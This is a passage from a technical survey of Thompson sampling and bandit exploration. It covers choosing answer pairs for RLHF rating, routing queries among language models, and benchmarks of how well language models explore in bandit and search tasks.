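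The Gittins theorem requires that actions be independent, that each action change only when it is taken, and that rewards be discounted geometrically over an unlimited number of rounds. It doesn't cover the search problem, where groups have items in common, or contextual models in which actions share weights. It also doesn't give the optimal plan for a fixed number of rounds, although Sellke and Valiant cite efficient approximations whose reward is within a constant factor of the optimum. Even where the theorem applies, Russo and colleagues note that computing the indices is much more demanding than Thompson sampling, because each index requires solving a separate optimal stopping problem.

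### When the weaknesses matter

Thompson sampling suits problems where testing the most promising actions is the best way to learn which one is best, as Russo and colleagues put it. This describes many news sites and clinical trials, where trying an action mostly gives information about that action or similar ones. Thompson sampling does as badly as in the search problem only when some action reveals a great deal about others but can't be best itself. The factor-two theorem assumes independent actions, which rules out this kind of failure.

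The theorem is less useful for short horizons. The million items are independent, so Thompson sampling makes at most twice as many mistakes as the best rule. But hardly any rule finds the single best item in 100 rounds, so nearly every choice counts as a mistake under both Thompson sampling and satisficing, even though their regrets differ by a factor of five.

Pages that show several products at once are common, so the shop's problem matters more in practice than the search problem. But the shop may not need to calculate information ratios in full. If it made a separate posterior draw for each of its ten slots, the first page would cover nine or ten different types on average. Once the customer's type became clear, the draws would all give that type, and the page would fill with suitable products.

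## Collecting human ratings for language models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a rater reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. The company training the language model uses many such choices to adjust it. Choosing which two answers to show is a two-slot version of the problem a shop faces when it fills a page with ten products, where it can make a separate posterior draw for each slot.

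### The pair of answers is the action

The prompt is the context, the pair of answers sent to the rater is the action, and the rater's choice is the feedback. Because the feedback is a comparison rather than a number, researchers call this a contextual duelling bandit. A hundred candidate answers to one prompt make 4,950 pairs, and the rater usually sees only one pair. *Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models* (2023) points out that a language model can use human feedback only on answers it has generated.

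In RLHF, a reward model is a neural network that gives a score $r_\theta(x,y)$ to answer $y$ for prompt $x$. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns two scores into the probability that a rater prefers $y$ to $y'$:

$$P(y\succ y'\mid x,\theta)=\frac{e^{r_\theta(x,y)}}{e^{r_\theta(x,y)}+e^{r_\theta(x,y')}}.$$

A lead of one point corresponds to a preference of 73%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to every answer for a prompt changes nothing. Developers usually fit the reward model by maximum likelihood, often with a penalty on large weights:

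$$\hat\theta=\arg\max_\theta\sum_i\log P(y_i^+\succ y_i^-\mid x_i,\theta),$$

where $y_i^+$ is the answer that the rater preferred and $y_i^-$ is the other one. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, call the usual way of choosing pairs passive exploration. The language model generates two different answers at random, and the rater compares them. These pairs represent what the model tends to write, but the finished system has to pick out the best answers it could write. Only about 2% of random pairs include an answer in the top 1%, and about one pair in 10,000 includes two. The reward model therefore gets very little data for identifying the best answers.

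Some developers keep retraining the language model and collecting ratings on its new answers. This adds better answers to the data, but a style that the reward model underrates can then disappear from it, just as a treatment can be dropped after failing its first patient.

### Two draws, two answers

Double Thompson sampling, which Wu and Liu proposed in 2016, draws two reward models from the posterior and sends the rater each model's highest-scoring answer. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) notes that the exact posterior is intractable for nearly all reward models of this size, so it has to be approximated.

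Dwaracherla and colleagues use an epistemic neural network, which takes an extra input $z$ along with the prompt and the answer. Each value of $z$ gives a different set of scores, so picking $z$ at random serves as a posterior draw. In their version, $z$ selects one network from an ensemble of ten small ones, each of which takes the output of a larger language model's last layer as input. All ten are trained on the same ratings, but a penalty pulls each network's weights back towards their random starting values, so the networks' scores still differ where there are few ratings.

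For each prompt, the algorithm works as follows:

1. The language model generates 100 answers.
2. The algorithm picks one of the ten networks at random and takes the answer with the highest score.
3. It picks a network at random again and takes that network's highest-scoring answer.
4. If the two answers are the same, it repeats step 3, up to 30 times. If they still match, it picks the second answer at random.
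5. The rater compares the two answers. After every 32 comparisons, all ten networks train on the recent ratings.

Suppose nine of the ten networks score answer A highest and the tenth scores answer B highest. A single draw would pick B only 10% of the time, but with the repeated draws in step 4, the rater sees both A and B about 96% of the time. Exploration therefore doesn't fade as it does in ordinary Thompson sampling. Continued exploration would be a drawback on a news site, where every poor choice loses a click. It matters less with paid raters, because they lose nothing by reading a worse answer and the aim is a better model afterwards. When ratings come from live users, the quality of the answers they see matters too, and *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* treats that as a separate setting.

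### A tenth of the ratings

Dwaracherla and colleagues compared double Thompson sampling with passive exploration, Boltzmann exploration and infomax. Boltzmann exploration uses a single fitted reward model and favours answers with higher scores, and it worked best when it was nearly greedy. Infomax sends raters the pair of answers whose preference probability varies most between the networks.

The language model, Google's Gemini Nano, stayed the same throughout. To measure progress, the researchers took the highest-scoring of 100 answers to each test prompt and estimated how often raters would prefer it to an ordinary Gemini Nano answer. Double Thompson sampling did best, matching the result of 30,000 passive ratings with about a tenth as many. Infomax did very well at first but fell far behind later, perhaps because it kept selecting answers that earlier ratings had already shown to be poor.

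In one example, raters would prefer the first of two answers 57.5% of the time. After 40,000 ratings, the reward model from Boltzmann exploration still ranked the two in the wrong order. The one from double Thompson sampling had also been wrong at times, but its uncertainty range always included the correct order, and it ended up ranking them correctly. Detecting a preference this weak at two standard errors would take about 170 ratings of the same pair, so a reward model has to learn it mostly from other prompts.

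The raters in this experiment were simulated by a reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro and fitted to real human preferences. It predicted the human choice in about 75% of held-out pairs. The same reward model judged the final answers, so the test measures how quickly each method learns that model's preferences. The passive baseline may be weaker than normal practice, because every method trained on only its latest 3,200 ratings at any time, whereas a company with 30,000 ratings would normally use them all.

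Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), some of whom worked on the earlier study, ran a much larger test in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They trained a nine-billion-parameter language model on up to 200,000 prompts, again with a simulated rater. Their baseline, offline RLHF, collects all its ratings on answers from the original model before training anything. The new method needed fewer than 20,000 ratings to match the baseline's result from 200,000.

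This tenfold saving combines two changes. First, the method updates both the reward model and the language model after every 64 ratings, so raters see answers from the improved model. Earlier attempts at this often collapsed during training, which Asghari and colleagues prevent by adding a small positive constant to each training signal. Second, the method uses an ensemble of 100 networks to choose which two of 16 answers to send to raters. Continuous updating with randomly chosen pairs did much better than offline RLHF, and choosing the pairs by uncertainty improved results further.

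The second change is the infomax rule that had fallen behind in 2024. One possible reason for its success is that the 16 answers now come from a language model that keeps improving, so even the most uncertain pair usually contains reasonable answers. The experiment didn't include double Thompson sampling, so it doesn't show which rule would be better in this setting.

Asghari and colleagues also project that a million ratings collected with their method would match a billion collected offline. They estimated this thousandfold saving by fitting a two-parameter curve to each method's results. The offline curve has to extend to 5,000 times as many ratings as the data cover, so the projection is much weaker evidence than the measured tenfold saving.

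### When two good answers teach too little

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, obtained a very different result for double Thompson sampling. They had 30 language models answer each prompt, used an ensemble to choose two of the answers, and used a large language model as the rater. They then trained a new language model and a new reward model on each finished dataset. They trained the language model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

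The table gives the improvement over the starting model on benchmarks that score from 0 to 1. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 for the language model and below 0.02 for the reward model as noise.

| How the pair was chosen | Language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Infomax | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | 0.127 | 0.312 |
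| Largest plausible difference in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| A large model's answer over a small one's, with no rating | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Double Thompson sampling did worse than random choice on both measures. It found good answers, but it often paired two strong ones, which differed too little for the new models to learn much from them. The reverse version keeps the first draw and uses the second to find the answer with the lowest score. A language model trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs did better than one trained on 60,000 random pairs.

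A linear model helps to show why similar answers can teach so little. If $b$ and $b'$ are the answers' features and $p$ is the probability of the rater's preferring the first, one comparison adds

$$p(1-p)\,(b-b')(b-b')^\top$$

to the information about the weights. This plays the same role as $bb^\top$ in the matrix $B$ for linear rewards. The first factor is largest for an even contest, but the second shrinks with the square of the distance between the answers. Take a pair with a 57% preference and another that is five times as far apart in the same direction, with a preference of 82%. The second pair provides about 15 times as much information.

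The two results for double Thompson sampling come from different tasks. In 2024, the reward model was used to pick the best of 100 answers from one language model, so ratings of close contenders were useful. In 2026, the new models had to learn more general differences between good and bad answers. The training method also matters. Double Thompson sampling and random choice both did much better when models were trained with two alternatives to DPO, though only on large datasets. A developer therefore has to decide how the ratings will be used before choosing a rule for collecting them.

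### Choosing which model answers

Many services have several language models and must choose one to answer each query. A simple approach gives each model a Beta posterior for its success rate. *Alliance of Stochastic Routing and Reinforcement Fusion for Multi-Model Reasoning* (2026) notes that this approach pools all queries, so each posterior converges to the model's average accuracy.

Suppose model A succeeds on 90% of maths questions and 50% of writing tasks, while model B succeeds on 60% and 70%. If the two types of query are equally common, A succeeds on 70% overall and B on 65%. A rule that ignores the type of query will settle on A, but sending maths to A and writing to B would raise the success rate to 80%.

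Bae, Son and Lee (2026), in *Learning to Route and Schedule LLMs from User Retrials*, present an algorithm that uses the query as context and learns from whether users retry, without asking them for ratings. Each query stays in a queue until the user accepts an answer. The algorithm chooses which waiting query to serve and which model or small set of models should answer it. This goes slightly beyond a contextual bandit, because a bad choice affects which queries are waiting in the next round. The method also assumes that dissatisfied users try again, so it can't distinguish a user who gives up from a satisfied one.

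The algorithm fits its weights by penalised maximum likelihood and then draws from a normal distribution around the fit,

$$\tilde\theta\sim\mathcal N\!\left(\hat\theta,\ \alpha^2V^{-1}\right).$$

The matrix $V$ corresponds to $B$ in Agrawal and Goyal's linear algorithm. The factor $\alpha$ widens the draws much as their inflation does, and grows roughly with $\sqrt d$ for $d$ features. The algorithm makes one draw when the service shows one answer. When the service shows two, the algorithm makes nine draws and scores each model by its highest, which makes the choice more optimistic.

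Bae and colleagues also add forced exploration. When a new query arrives after round $t$, the algorithm ignores the draws with probability $\min(1,c/\sqrt{t+1})$ and serves that query with the next model, or set of models, on a fixed rota. With $c=1$, this probability is about 1% by round 10,000, and the forced choices add up to at most about 200 by then. Regret from routing grows as

$$\tilde O(d^{3/2}\sqrt t).$$

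An upper-confidence-bound version would have a bound of order $d\sqrt t$, so the extra factor of $\sqrt d$ from linear Thompson sampling appears here too.

A second theorem shows that the queue eventually becomes almost as short as under the best possible routing, but its bound is too loose to predict queue lengths in practice. With ten features, 10,000 rounds and all other constants set to 1, the bound's main term exceeds 600 million queries, although at most 10,000 could have arrived. In experiments, the method did better than existing routers on simulated data and on three public datasets of model performance.

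### Language models as decision-makers

A language model can also choose the actions itself, given a prompt that describes the options and lists past rewards. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested this with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. In its main problem, one of five buttons gave a reward 60% of the time, and each of the other four did so 40% of the time.

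In more than 60% of runs with a basic prompt, GPT-4 stopped pressing the best button early on and never returned to it, as a greedy rule often does. Some other setups failed because they kept pressing all the buttons about equally. The only setup that explored well used GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a summary of each button's average reward, and instructions to reason before answering. Without the summary, the same setup failed. Summaries are easy to make for five buttons, but in a contextual problem each combination of context and action may occur only a few times.

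Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, had language models carry out the steps of Thompson sampling explicitly. In one call, the model updates a written description of what is known and how uncertain that knowledge is. In another, it writes one plausible hypothesis, and in a third, it chooses the best action under that hypothesis. When the starting description said that each button had a $\text{Beta}(1,1)$ prior, GPT-4o kept the correct tallies without further instructions.

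The difficult part was getting the language model to draw a random hypothesis. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a language model chooses its words. At a temperature of 1, the "random" hypothesis often favoured whichever button had given the most reward, so the method became nearly greedy. At 1.2 it explored more and had lower regret over 100 rounds than ordinary Thompson sampling. That comparison used only 20 runs, and rules that explore less can look better over a short period. The randomness from a fixed temperature, like that from dropout, may also not shrink as data accumulate.

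The approach is more useful when the hypotheses are hard to write as a formula. In one test, the agent had 20 turns to solve a customer's technical problem by asking questions or suggesting solutions. GPT-4o first wrote a list of possible causes with a probability for each. Sometimes the true solution was missing from this list, and the approach then had no clear advantage over other agents. When Arumugam and Griffiths made sure the list included the true solution, the approach did far better than the others.

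### Current models

As of late 2026, language models can explore well in small problems with clear feedback and neutral labels. They are still unreliable when labels mislead, measurements are noisy or there are many options. In the tests so far, simple programs often do better.

In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) used three actions with fixed rewards of 75, 50 and 25, so one trial of each was enough to find the best. They changed only the actions' names. The table gives regret in a clothing recommendation task, on a scale from 0 for always choosing the best action to 1 for always choosing the worst. An upper-confidence-bound rule, which ignores names, scored 0.15.

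| Names of the actions | Qwen3-32B | OLMo-3.1 32B | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Ranks, in the right order | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Ranks, reversed | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Descriptions of clothes, misleading | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.56 |

The names act as a strong prior, and Qwen and OLMo mostly stayed with the action whose name sounded best. A warning about misleading names plus an instruction to explore usually helped, but by very different amounts. The models are fairly small, and each result comes from only ten runs.

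Larger models have trouble with harder searches. In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) gave models a limited number of queries to find the highest point of a hidden curve, the best node in a tree and the best settings for a set of switches. GPT-5's scores were 62% to 93% of those achieved by a few lines of code. The models tended to commit too early to a mediocre solution. Splitting the queries among several independent attempts improved their results, although JafariRaviz and colleagues prove that this can't help a searcher who already uses the queries optimally.

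*Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, October 2026) is the newest test. It gives a model 60 noisy measurements to find a good protein variant, and the model can use each one on a new variant or one already measured. On a synthetic problem, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 used 75% of its measurements on repeats, GPT-6.1 Sol 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 14%. All three chose worse variants than a simple script did. Their choices had true values of 7.62, 7.67 and 7.69, while the script's had 7.87. The starting variant had a true value of 6.87, and the best possible one 8.76.

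On two real protein datasets, GPT-6.1 Sol did slightly better than the script, though the differences may be due to chance. The script had an advantage because Karim and Keon set its number of repeats after seeing which number worked best. Some of the excess repetition had little to do with weighing exploration against exploitation. The models that repeated too much had trouble thinking of new variants, and they repeated less when given a list of untried ones.

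These tests don't include the strongest models of late 2026, and Karim and Keon's agents had no tools and little or no time to reason. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) reviews other research, which found that extra training, or help from a standard bandit algorithm, improves exploration. For problems with a known list of actions and numerical rewards, a model that can run code can more simply write a short Thompson sampling program and use it to make the draws.
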